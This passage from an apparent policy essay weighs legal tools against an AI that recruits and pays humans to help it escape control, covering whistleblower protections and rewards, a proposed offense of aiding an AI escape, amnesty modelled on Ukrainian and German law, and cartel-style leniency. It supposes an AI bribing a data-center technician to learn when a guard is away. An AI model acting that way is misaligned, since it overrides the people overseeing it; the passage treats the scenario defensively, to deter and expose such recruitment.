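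Existing laws do more to protect people who report dangers than to pay them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. But it protects only employees responsible for managing serious safety risks, so a technician at a separate data center company would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed wider protection that included contractors. Neither measure offers a reward for reporting. The US State Department does offer up to $10 million for information on people who carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure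 for foreign governments, and a similar reward could be offered for reports about AIs.

Existing laws against computer misuse, sabotage and theft of trade secrets would cover many of the jobs an AI might want done, but spying laws usually require the involvement of a foreign power, and an AI acting for itself is not one. A new offense of knowingly helping an AI escape human control would close that gap, though prosecutors would still have to prove what the helper knew. The penalty would not deter a recruit who was sure that the AI would win, and a harsh one could make people who have already helped too afraid to come forward.

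An amnesty is meant for people the AI has already recruited. Ukraine's criminal code exempts a citizen recruited for treason from punishment if they did nothing to carry out the task and voluntarily reported the contact. German courts can reduce or waive punishment even for someone who worked for a foreign intelligence service, if they voluntarily stopped and disclosed what they knew. The German rule is the better model for a technician who has already told the AI when the guard is away, though it leaves the outcome to a judge. A frightened person might need a firmer promise, such as no prosecution for anyone who comes forward before serious harm occurs.

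Companies that secretly fix prices face a related problem, because each depends on the others to keep quiet. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing leniency to the first member of such a cartel to confess, if no investigation was under way. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose around that time and then fell below the earlier level. This pattern is consistent with the policy first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. A similar offer could make an AI's recruits worry that another helper would confess first.

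An amnesty could tempt some people to take the AI's money and then confess. Requiring them to hand over the payment and report quickly would remove most of the temptation. It would also make advance payment riskier for the AI, since a recruit could agree to help, take the money straight to security and collect the reward for reporting the offer.
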